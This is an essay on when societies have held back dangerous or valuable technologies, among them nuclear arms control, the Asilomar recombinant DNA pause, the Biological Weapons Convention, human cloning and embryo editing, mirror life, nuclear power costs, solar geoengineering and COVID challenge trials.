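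New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, but Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026) says President Trump declined a proposal from President Putin and wants talks that include China. It warns that the two countries could now increase their deployed long-range weapons for the first time in more than 35 years. They have also stopped exchanging the official figures the treaty required, so each must rely more on its own intelligence.

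The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is still in force, bans nuclear weapons for all its members except the five that had tested them before 1968. In return, those five accepted a legal obligation on disarmament in Article VI, which NTI's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection* describes. Other members complain that the five have not kept it. In May 2026 a conference to review the treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. A SIPRI researcher quoted by the German broadcaster DW says that nuclear policy in Finland and Sweden has changed drastically since they joined NATO. If more governments decide that they need nuclear weapons or another country's protection, today's total of nine nuclear-armed countries may start to look like a product of Cold War alliances and the years just after the Cold War.

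### Whether the bomb could be uninvented

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb is only partly true. The paper distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which they can't. If building nuclear weapons also depends on tacit knowledge, the ability to build them could be lost when the designers die without training successors. A later government would then have to reinvent the bomb, which is harder than copying it.

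*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by MacKenzie and Spinardi, gives a short version of their evidence. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The work needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Even with Stalin's full support, Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos also took longer to build a bomb in Britain. American designers interviewed by MacKenzie and Spinardi insisted that computer programs of up to a million lines could not replace their judgement. No more than a few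 dozen people in the United States had full experience of designing the weapons.

An American example supports the view that knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons can be lost. Around 2000 the government wanted to renew an old type of warhead and found that it no longer knew how to make one of the materials, code-named Fogbank. Workers rebuilt the process from the records, but the new material was not right. They eventually discovered that an impurity had made the original material work, which its makers had not known.

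But the workers recovered the process within a few years, in a country with a large nuclear industry. Even slow reinvention can be much too fast for disarmament to be permanent. The Soviet case is also weaker evidence than it seems. Soviet engineers tested their bomb within months of having enough plutonium, so making the plutonium may account for most of the four years. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists many other things a country needs, including processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of missing skills from that of missing factories.

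Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment that is evidence against this. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about bomb design to design a bomb from published sources. By 1967 they had a plan for a plutonium bomb that experts considered credible. They did not have to build it, and tacit knowledge should matter most in the building. But MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that people prepared to take short cuts could put together a crude bomb reasonably quickly, and that South Africa had done so to some extent. Anyone starting again would also know that the bomb works, which the scientists of 1942 did not.

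The conditions for uninvention do not exist. Design work would have to stop for a generation, but Gusterson (2005) describes American laboratories using simulations to train new scientists because they could no longer test, and all nine nuclear states are modernising their weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, therefore treats the loss of skills as one part of "unmaking" a whole weapons complex, along with its materials, its institutions and the meaning that people attach to the weapons. This is more plausible than relying on the loss of skills alone. It also makes forgetting less important, since people can give up a weapon that they still know how to make, as South Africa did. Lost skills would mainly help by lengthening the time between a government's decision to rearm and its first usable bomb, which would give other countries longer to notice.

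### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Nobody has used nuclear weapons to destroy a city, the greatest harm they can do, since Nagasaki. Deterrence partly explains this, because the Soviet Union could retaliate from the 1950s onwards. It does not easily explain why the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan chose not to use nuclear weapons on opponents who had none, even though they lost those wars. Some historians think that leaders had come to regard using nuclear weapons as shameful, and American officials did worry about how the world would react.

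Luck also played a part. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by one account, officers on a Soviet submarine had to talk their captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is limited evidence about how well the weapon is controlled. If the chance of nuclear war were 3% every year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be 0.97^81, or about 8%. If it were 1% every year, the chance would be about 44%, so the outcome would not be surprising. But a risk of 1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of nuclear war over a century. The record is therefore good evidence that the danger was never as high as many people feared in the 1950s, but it does not show whether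 the weapon is under control or the world has so far been about as lucky as a person who calls a coin toss correctly.

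## Genetic engineering and biological weapons

A country that wants nuclear weapons needs reactors or enrichment plants, which other countries can often detect. Biologists need much less equipment, and most of it has ordinary uses in medicine, so it is harder to check whether they have kept a promise not to do certain work. Scientists and governments both made such promises in the 1970s. Molecular biologists voluntarily paused some of their own experiments in 1974, and nobody seems to have broken the pause. Governments promised much more in a treaty against biological weapons, which came into force the next year. The Soviet Union had helped to write the treaty but violated it from the start.

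### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene, and urged her supervisor, Paul Berg, to stop the work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg saw no real danger at first. Mertz, who already had doubts about genetic engineering, gave up the project, and Berg later agreed to postpone it.

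By 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco had made it much easier to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Biologists call such combinations recombinant DNA. Some of them asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and in July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new kinds of resistance to antibiotics or join genes from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that there are no known violations.

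In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. They had hardly any data on the risks. Most voted to resume the experiments under safety rules. However, *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) notes that Cohen and James Watson voted against the organisers' document. Watson had signed Berg's letter and then changed his mind.

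*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles they adopted: scientists should plan containment as part of each experiment and match it to the estimated risk. In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines with four levels of physical containment. The lowest, P1, required ordinary good practice, and the highest, P4, required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. The guidelines also graded the bacteria. For riskier experiments, scientists had to use a strain so weak that on average only one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The weakened bacteria were still useful for copying genes, so this was the same kind of redirection that made boilers and bicycles safer.

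The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing its funding, but this gave it no power over companies that paid for their own research. Members of Congress proposed several bills to regulate the work, but Congress passed none of them.

A race to make insulin in bacteria soon put the rules under pressure. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier for the insulin gene that the NIH had not yet certified. His team learned of the breach on 4 February and kept working with the cloned genes, but eventually destroyed them. The university investigated only after rumours had spread. Yi quotes an observer in Boyer's laboratory who wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

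Boyer had founded a company, Genentech, which avoided the strictest rules by building an artificial insulin gene instead of copying a natural one. It produced insulin this way in 1978. Yi thinks another group might have succeeded first if the Asilomar conference had never happened. The safety rules therefore changed how a company made a drug, much as petrol taxes changed what carmakers patented.

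The NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978, as scientists came to think the risks were small. By 2015, according to Grace, the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists had done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

### Self-government or a way to avoid outside control

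Historians still disagree about what Asilomar achieved. Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, reports that the historian Luis Campos finds three competing accounts. In the first, the meeting was a model of responsible self-government. In the second, it was a needless disruption of science, and in the third, a self-serving attempt by an elite to escape regulation.

Supporters of the third account can point to the agenda. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of the new methods. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research, but did not. Most participants also did not know that Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, during the moratorium.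 In an essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of human genetic engineering, Benjamin Hurlbut grants that such self-regulation can win public acquiescence but argues that it also breeds distrust.

Berg answered that the other subjects were still far off and that the scientists had to deal first with the danger they had raised themselves. He thought they won the public's trust because they spoke up before anyone accused them. But he also counted avoiding restrictive national laws as a success, and said the participants had a stake in not leaving the rules to others. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the scientists as publicly announcing their own restraint before anyone could impose it on them.

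The first and third accounts can both be true. Scientists who wanted to keep control of their field had a reason to write rules strict enough to satisfy the public, and these rules made their own research harder. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, for example, had to take its insulin work to a high-containment laboratory in Britain. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) concludes from the history of the guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves.

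That conclusion is fair for the conditions of 1975, which were unusually favorable. Only a handful of laboratories could do the work, most of the American ones depended on one funder, and the pause lasted about seven months. The good safety record is also weak evidence that the rules would have worked, because the danger turned out to be slight. If the bacteria had been as dangerous as Pollack feared, the breach in San Francisco might have been a disaster. In 2004, Berg doubted that the model would work for disputes such as those over embryonic stem cells and genetically modified crops, where people often have money at stake or disagree about ethics and religion.

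### A treaty without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. The country had run a large programme since the Second World War, so it was giving up weapons it already had. Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons would be much use to a country that could retaliate with nuclear ones. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to get a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

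Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the British draft banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but Soviet and American negotiators removed both provisions. Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons.

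At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated that any country has undertaken. Much of the programme belonged to an organisation called Biopreparat, which claimed to make medicines and vaccines. One of its aims was to apply the new molecular biology to weapons, the subject Baltimore had kept off the agenda at Asilomar.

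Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme but could not confirm it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Chas (2022) writes that the full extent of the programme emerged only after two people defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, left in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy chief, left in 1992. In 1990 the United States and Britain formally complained to Moscow. Alibek later recalled taking Biopreparat's written denial to a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew none of it was true.

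President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme existed and ordered it closed. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program*, say that his decree was "not obeyed". Iraq also broke the treaty, and inspectors uncovered its programme only because Iraq had lost a war and had to let them in.

The convention still has no formal system for checking compliance. Negotiators spent years on one, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and might expose honest companies' secrets. The first objection is plausible, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can look alike. Governments can complain to the UN Security Council, but *Biological Weapons Convention*, another encyclopedia article, says that only Russia has done so, making discredited allegations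 in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine.

The 1974 pause was easier to keep than the treaty, so the scientists' record does not show that they are better than governments at keeping promises. Scientists usually get credit for a result by publishing it, so a biologist who broke the pause would have had to give up the credit or reveal the breach. A weapons programme can be worth having even if nobody else knows about it. The scientists also promised to wait only until a conference could meet, whereas the treaty has no end date.

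The Soviet programme is fair evidence for the pessimist's adoption claim. A government that already had thousands of nuclear weapons still wanted biological ones, and it spent heavily on them while publicly condemning them. Alibek wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. But the United States did give up its biological weapons, and there is no sign that the Soviet Union gained any advantage as a result. This is hard to reconcile with Ellul's law that people use every technique as soon as they have it. It fits Dafoe's theory better, since giving up a weapon that adds almost nothing to a country's power should put it at little competitive disadvantage.

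### Human cloning

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, and many people expected cloned children to follow soon. Dozens of countries banned the cloning of babies, though the United States has never passed a federal ban. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration against human cloning, but it is not binding, because governments could not agree whether to allow cloned embryos for research.

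Nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born. A company linked to a UFO religion claimed in 2002 that one had been, but never allowed the DNA test that could have confirmed it. Someone might have succeeded in secret, but a fertility clinic would have needed many women to donate eggs and carry pregnancies, and one of them would probably have talked.

Cloning has improved since Dolly the sheep, who was the only success in 277 attempts. Chinese researchers announced two cloned monkeys in 2018, after implanting dozens of embryos in other monkeys. Companies now clone pet dogs for about $50,000 and sell cloned horses to polo teams. People have therefore adopted cloning where it is legal and customers want it. The likely miscarriages and deformities deterred doctors who might otherwise have tried to clone humans, and few parents want a clone when they can have a child by other means. Giving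 up human cloning therefore required little sacrifice, and no country became weaker by banning it.

### Gene-edited children

Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, has a more obvious use because it could spare families from inherited diseases. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Most scientists condemned him, partly because doctors already had safe ways to stop a father from passing on the virus. Foong (2025), in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, reports that He Jiankui served three years in prison, that China changed its law, and that he has gone back to gene-editing research without government support.

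A journalist, not an inspector, found He Jiankui's clinical trial in a public register shortly before He announced the births. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and not reported them. He seems to have wanted fame, which he could not have gained in secret, so a clinic working only for money might be harder to detect.

After the births, scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium, Yeager reported in *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing*. Governments have not agreed on one, but many have national bans. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a survey, found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted doing so.

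The restraint is now under more pressure. Undark (2026) reports that three start-ups had considered editing embryos for use in pregnancies, although one of them, Manhattan Genomics, shut down in March 2026. Critics fear that such companies will move to countries with weaker laws. In November 2025, after similar reports, three organisations repeated their call for a ten-year moratorium in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Editing methods are also improving. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, cites work at Columbia University on a more precise way to edit embryos, and also supports a temporary moratorium.

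A sceptic might say that people find restraint easy when the advantage is small or slow to arrive, and the advantage of embryo editing is both. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, give "lack of medical need" as one of their three reasons to wait, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. If a government began editing embryos in 2026 to produce cleverer or healthier citizens, the first of them would not start work until the 2040s, which would give its rivals two decades to copy it. In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas lists uncertain benefits, a lack of profitable uses along the way and public aversion among the conditions that have helped restraint in the past.

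Cloning and gene editing don't tell us much about technologies that would give a country power within a year or two. Their slow payoff explains why governments have not raced each other to develop them, but parents and clinics don't have to wait for a national advantage. A clinic could charge a rich couple for an edited embryo this year, and as far as anyone knows, none has. The threat of prison, the medical risk to the child and the likely damage to a doctor's career better explain this, and people deliberately created the first and last of these deterrents.

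### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but life uses mostly one form of each. For example, its proteins consist almost entirely of "left-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but for some years a few biologists considered making one a long-term goal.

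On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists asked the world not to make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. The group included two Nobel laureates, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, and it supported its warning with a 299-page report. The immune system recognises microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so it might fail to notice a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. If it escaped, it might therefore infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that the scientists thought making one was at least a decade away, and that several of them had previously hoped to do it. They now wanted nobody to make one without convincing evidence that it would be safe, whereas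 the scientists at Asilomar had been looking for a safe way to resume their experiments.

The warning rests on inference because no mirror bacterium exists to study. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article from kz24.news, notes that British government advisers saw arguments in both directions. A mirror bacterium might escape the immune system, but it might also find it harder to infect ordinary cells, and it would find fewer nutrients it could use. Even a small chance of an uncontrollable epidemic is a good reason not to make one, since the known benefits are modest. The main benefit, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, is that companies could grow mirror bacteria to produce large amounts of drugs made from mirror molecules, which may last longer in the body than ordinary drugs. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules without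 living mirror cells, and the scientists who issued the warning want to let that work continue.

Funders and international bodies have responded quickly to mirror life, a technology that may be ten years off, though none of the steps described here is legally binding. Ecoticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on making mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund such work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, to prepare for stronger action by governments. Scientists met to discuss mirror life in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and in Singapore in September 2026. In July 2026 the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone from creating it.

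Scientists have not settled which research leading to a mirror organism should stop. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that making mirror genomes or full sets of mirror proteins could be a key step towards such an organism, but parts of the same research may lead to useful drugs. The blog post *Mirror Life* (2025) points to two articles in *Nature* that debated where to draw the line before the Manchester meeting. If scientists draw it at the finished bacterium, anyone could do everything but the last step without breaking a rule. If they draw it much earlier, they give up more potentially useful research and will find it harder to persuade the people whose work they want to stop.

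The promise seems to be holding for now. The scientists who gave the warning do not believe that anyone is trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The work would take large investments and unusual ingredients, so suppliers who screened their orders might notice an attempt. A government could probably hide one, as the Soviet Union hid a much larger programme, but it is hard to see what it would gain from a germ that threatened its own people as much as anyone else's.

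Mirror life is a rare test of the invention claim, because people are trying to prevent an invention instead of controlling its use. They have cut the number of attempts to nearly zero, which in Price's model should delay the invention for a long time. But chemists are still making larger mirror molecules, and other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, and both kinds of work bring mirror life closer. The UN's scientific advisers concluded in March 2026 that "the ability to develop [mirror life] is growing", as BBC Science Focus reports. As the remaining work shrinks, more laboratories will be able to do it, including some whose scientists never agreed to hold back.

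## Nuclear power and solar geoengineering

Most countries lost very little by giving up germ weapons or human cloning. People have also held back technologies that promised large benefits, which is harder to explain for those who think harmful technologies cannot be avoided. Nuclear reactors make electricity with little air pollution or carbon dioxide, yet several rich countries have stopped building them or closed the ones they had. Solar geoengineering might cool the Earth fairly cheaply by reflecting some sunlight back into space, but no government has tried it.

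### The AI Impacts case studies

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that mainly studies the future of AI, investigates when people will forgo a technology despite a large incentive to pursue it. A case qualifies if somebody might have expected to gain a lot from the technology but passed it up because of harms that would not have affected them directly, such as risks to distant people. A company that drops a product because it expects to lose money does not count.

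The researchers look for possible cases of restraint by brainstorming, reading and asking around, and then study the promising ones. This is a reasonable way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how common restraint is, because nobody counts the cases in which people gave in to temptation.

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher on the project, has completed three case studies. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists his estimates of what people went without:

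| Technology | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 |

These figures are only orders of magnitude, and some depend on generous assumptions. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger's detailed study of nuclear power, gives a saving of $16 billion a year for the United States, which is above the range in the table. He assumed that reactors replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, and that each megawatt-hour cost $20 less. The switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. If the reactors replaced natural gas instead, they would save almost no money and about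 2,000 lives a year. The difference matters because gas was replacing coal anyway, and coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% in 2010 to 20% in 2022.

The $20 is itself a guess about what reactors could have cost. Heninger started from a price of $150 per megawatt-hour for a new American reactor. Construction accounts for about 80% of that, or $120. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, which would reduce the $120 to $30 and the total to $60.

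### Why reactors became expensive

If reactors become expensive whatever governments do, American utilities turned down a bad product, as motorists may have done with early electric cars, and did not resist a temptation. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, blames safety oversight for a tenfold rise in American construction costs. The primary studies support a large effect of oversight on costs, but not that figure.

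Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Overnight cost is the cost of building a plant, excluding interest during construction. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, uses their data to show American costs rising from about $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for the most expensive plants finished after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. This tenfold rise compares extremes. The median cost of reactors under construction at the time of the accident was 2.8 times that of earlier ones.

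Regulation was clearly part of the reason. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply. But the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report that costs had already risen by 15–20% in the year to March 1968. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that 40% of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than utilities expected, so they were cancelling coal plants too, though fewer of them.

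France is a useful comparison because it had one state-owned utility, standard designs and stable rules. Even so, *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000* (Grubler, 2009) found that the cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first and last generations of reactors. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) used newly published figures from the national audit office and found that costs rose by 3.8% a year, rather than the 9% that Grubler's figures implied. In this newer data, the most expensive reactors cost about twice as much per megawatt as the cheapest. The paper also found that builders got better at making the same type of reactor, but lost the benefit when they moved to a new one. Koomey and his co-authors, who include Grubler, object that the audit office left out €10 billion of engineering and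 other costs. The true increase was probably somewhere between the two estimates.

According to Pielke, South Korea's costs fell by about 40% from its first reactor to its most recent. But Koomey and colleagues note that the figures come from the country's nuclear utility and that nobody independent has audited them. Pielke also cites a study in which Chinese costs fell from about $5,200 per kilowatt to $1,300. So a country can probably build reactors cheaply if it repeats one design many times, but France's experience shows that this is hard to keep up. The $16 billion is best read as what Americans might have saved if they had managed this as well as the Koreans did.

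Germany is a clearer case because its reactors already existed, so nobody has to guess what they would have cost to build. After the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to close them. AI Impacts quotes an estimate by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that closing about half of them raised the cost of running the power system by $1.6 billion a year and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. They valued the benefit, in lower accident risk and less nuclear waste, at $0.2 billion. The decision is hard to reconcile with Ellul's automatism, since the government gave up working reactors that produced cheap power. Italy had already closed all four of its nuclear plants after the Chernobyl disaster, when Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum.

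### Reactors come back into favour

Political support for nuclear power has since recovered. In December 2023 more than 20 governments pledged to try to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. In May 2025 Belgium repealed its law to phase out reactors, and President Trump set a goal of quadrupling American capacity by the middle of the century. Technology companies want steady electricity for their data centres. C3 News Magazine reports that Amazon is investing in small reactors in Virginia and Washington state, and that Three Mile Island will reopen to supply Microsoft. (The reactor in question is the undamaged one, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money.)

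Building reactors has been much harder than pledging to build them. The only two that the United States has started and finished this century, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion. Pielke lists the Department of Energy's reasons, which include parts that failed their tests and workers who had no experience because the country had built almost no reactors for thirty years. The second reactor went better than the first, which supports Korzekwa's argument that when people stop using a technology they also stop learning how to make it cheaper, so a temporary halt can do lasting damage. Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* argues that solar panels and batteries have improved so much since 1980 that nuclear power will now have only a niche role. Germany and Taiwan, meanwhile, went ahead with phasing out nuclear power, closing their last reactors in April 2023 and May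 2025 respectively.

### Solar geoengineering

The most widely discussed form of geoengineering would use aircraft to spread tiny reflective particles in the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions also put reflective particles there, and the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world by about half a degree for about a year. Heninger estimates that a deliberate programme would cost $1–10 billion a year, plus perhaps $100 billion in side effects such as lower solar power output, and would avoid $1–10 trillion a year in damage from climate change by mid-century.

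He says the risks are much smaller than those of letting climate change continue, but also that large countries hold back because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small. It's hard to see how both can be right. The particles might shift rainfall or damage the ozone layer. If a programme stopped suddenly, the warming it had offset would return within a few years, which researchers call termination shock. Kaufman (2025), in *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?*, reports that more than 40 experts warned in September 2025 that geoengineering was very unlikely to work and likely to be dangerous, though he adds that other scientists are becoming more open to the idea.

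For decades most climate scientists avoided publishing on solar geoengineering. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland for work on the ozone layer, published an essay that took it seriously. Because he was so respected, the essay could undo much of the taboo. According to AI Impacts, the number of papers on the subject rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009.

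Outdoor experiments have been harder to start. In 2012, British researchers cancelled a test that would have sprayed water from a long hose attached to a balloon. A Harvard team wanted to fly a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021 to check its equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and environmental groups objected, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. That year the city council of Alameda, California, stopped researchers from spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier. These experiments were too small to affect the climate, but Katharine Ricke, a climate scientist quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), thinks people have good reason to worry about what they would lead to.

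Private companies have been less cautious. Since 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets has released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide and sold "cooling credits" to pay for them. The amounts are tiny, but in January 2023 the Mexican government said it would ban such experiments after learning of launches on its territory. Stardust, a company developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million in 2025. Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering, while a British government agency is funding research that includes small outdoor tests. CleanTechnica (2026) quotes scientists who fear uncoordinated injections "with no governance framework".

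The informal restraint on geoengineering seems to work best on the people most likely to study it carefully. University researchers depend on grants, advisory committees and the good opinion of their colleagues, whereas start-ups depend mostly on investors. The American rules on recombinant DNA had the same weakness, because they did not bind companies.

### Vaccine trials and blame

Researchers usually test a vaccine by giving it or a placebo to tens of thousands of people and waiting for some of them to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately infect a small number of healthy volunteers. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that early challenge trials would have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by one to eight months and saved 720,000 to 5.8 million years of life. If about ten years of life were lost with each death, that is roughly 70,000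 to 580,000 deaths, which overlaps with the lower part of Heninger's range.

The estimate assumes that researchers could have started quickly. In October 2020, the British government promised about $44 million for a challenge trial (Kahn, 2020, *U.K. drug trial will deliberately expose young people to coronavirus*). Researchers did not infect the first volunteers until March 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines, and their first task was to find a suitable dose of virus. *A bioethical case against using human challenge trials for COVID-19* (2021) emphasizes this timing, arguing that ordinary trials had already succeeded at record speed. There was no general ban on challenge trials, which Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* describes as standard practice for malaria and some other diseases, so the restraint in this case was a delay.

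Heninger attributes the delay mainly to the incentives of ethics committees. The United States required such committees from 1974, after the public learned that researchers in Tuskegee had left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. People will blame a committee if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but not for deaths that a faster trial would have prevented. Korzekwa thinks this also helps explain how nuclear regulators could impose such large costs. He adds that social norms make people obey these bodies. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk far more than a fine, because doctors might refuse to deal with it again.

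His other explanation is memorable accidents. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Chernobyl and Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite Tuskegee. Korzekwa says he can't tell how much these events changed people's minds and how much they gave existing opponents a better argument. In Germany, Fukushima seems to have done both. The country had a strong anti-nuclear movement long before the 2011 accident, but Merkel decided after it to close reactors whose lives she had recently extended.

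### Substitutes and missing winners

Barnett and colleagues object that nuclear power is easy to replace, which is mostly true for the people who decided to give it up. German voters still had electricity and did not see the extra deaths from coal smoke. But replacing nuclear power was easy for them only because other people bore much of the harm. Geoengineering has no cheap substitute, since cutting emissions costs far more. However, most of its benefits are decades away, so governments lose little by waiting another year.

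A more serious objection is that no single actor stood to collect most of the money. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and says the true temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. For geoengineering, Heninger puts the net gain to a large country at around $10 billion a year, at most a hundredth of the benefit to the world. Coastal cities could instead build sea walls for about the same price or less, and an oil company that tried it would risk losing its customers. *This technology could alter the entire planet*, a news report, quotes the head of a charity who says that poorer, hotter countries have the most to gain if geoengineering works. But those countries would also find it hardest to defy a great power that objected.

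The objection is weaker for vaccines. Drug companies may have gained little from selling them two months earlier, but governments were losing enormous sums every month and had the power to approve and pay for the trials. It is also weaker for Germany, where electricity customers paid for the closures. So people do sometimes refuse a valuable technology, which counts against the adoption claim. The cases provide less evidence about a technology that would quickly give one government or company a large advantage it could keep for itself.

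### Stopping the wrong technology

None of this shows that people can steer technology towards safety. On the figures Heninger uses, coal kills about 800 times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, and most of the deaths he attributes to nuclear power came from the evacuation around Fukushima. A country that closes its reactors and burns more coal shows that it can stop a technology, but it makes its people less safe.

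People can halt a technology without intending to. Heninger isn't sure whether American regulators and activists meant to stop the construction of reactors or whether the rules accumulated without that aim. If they did, the halt is an example of Winner's drift. A nuclear regulator must make reactors safe but has no duty to count the people who die because a utility built a coal plant instead.

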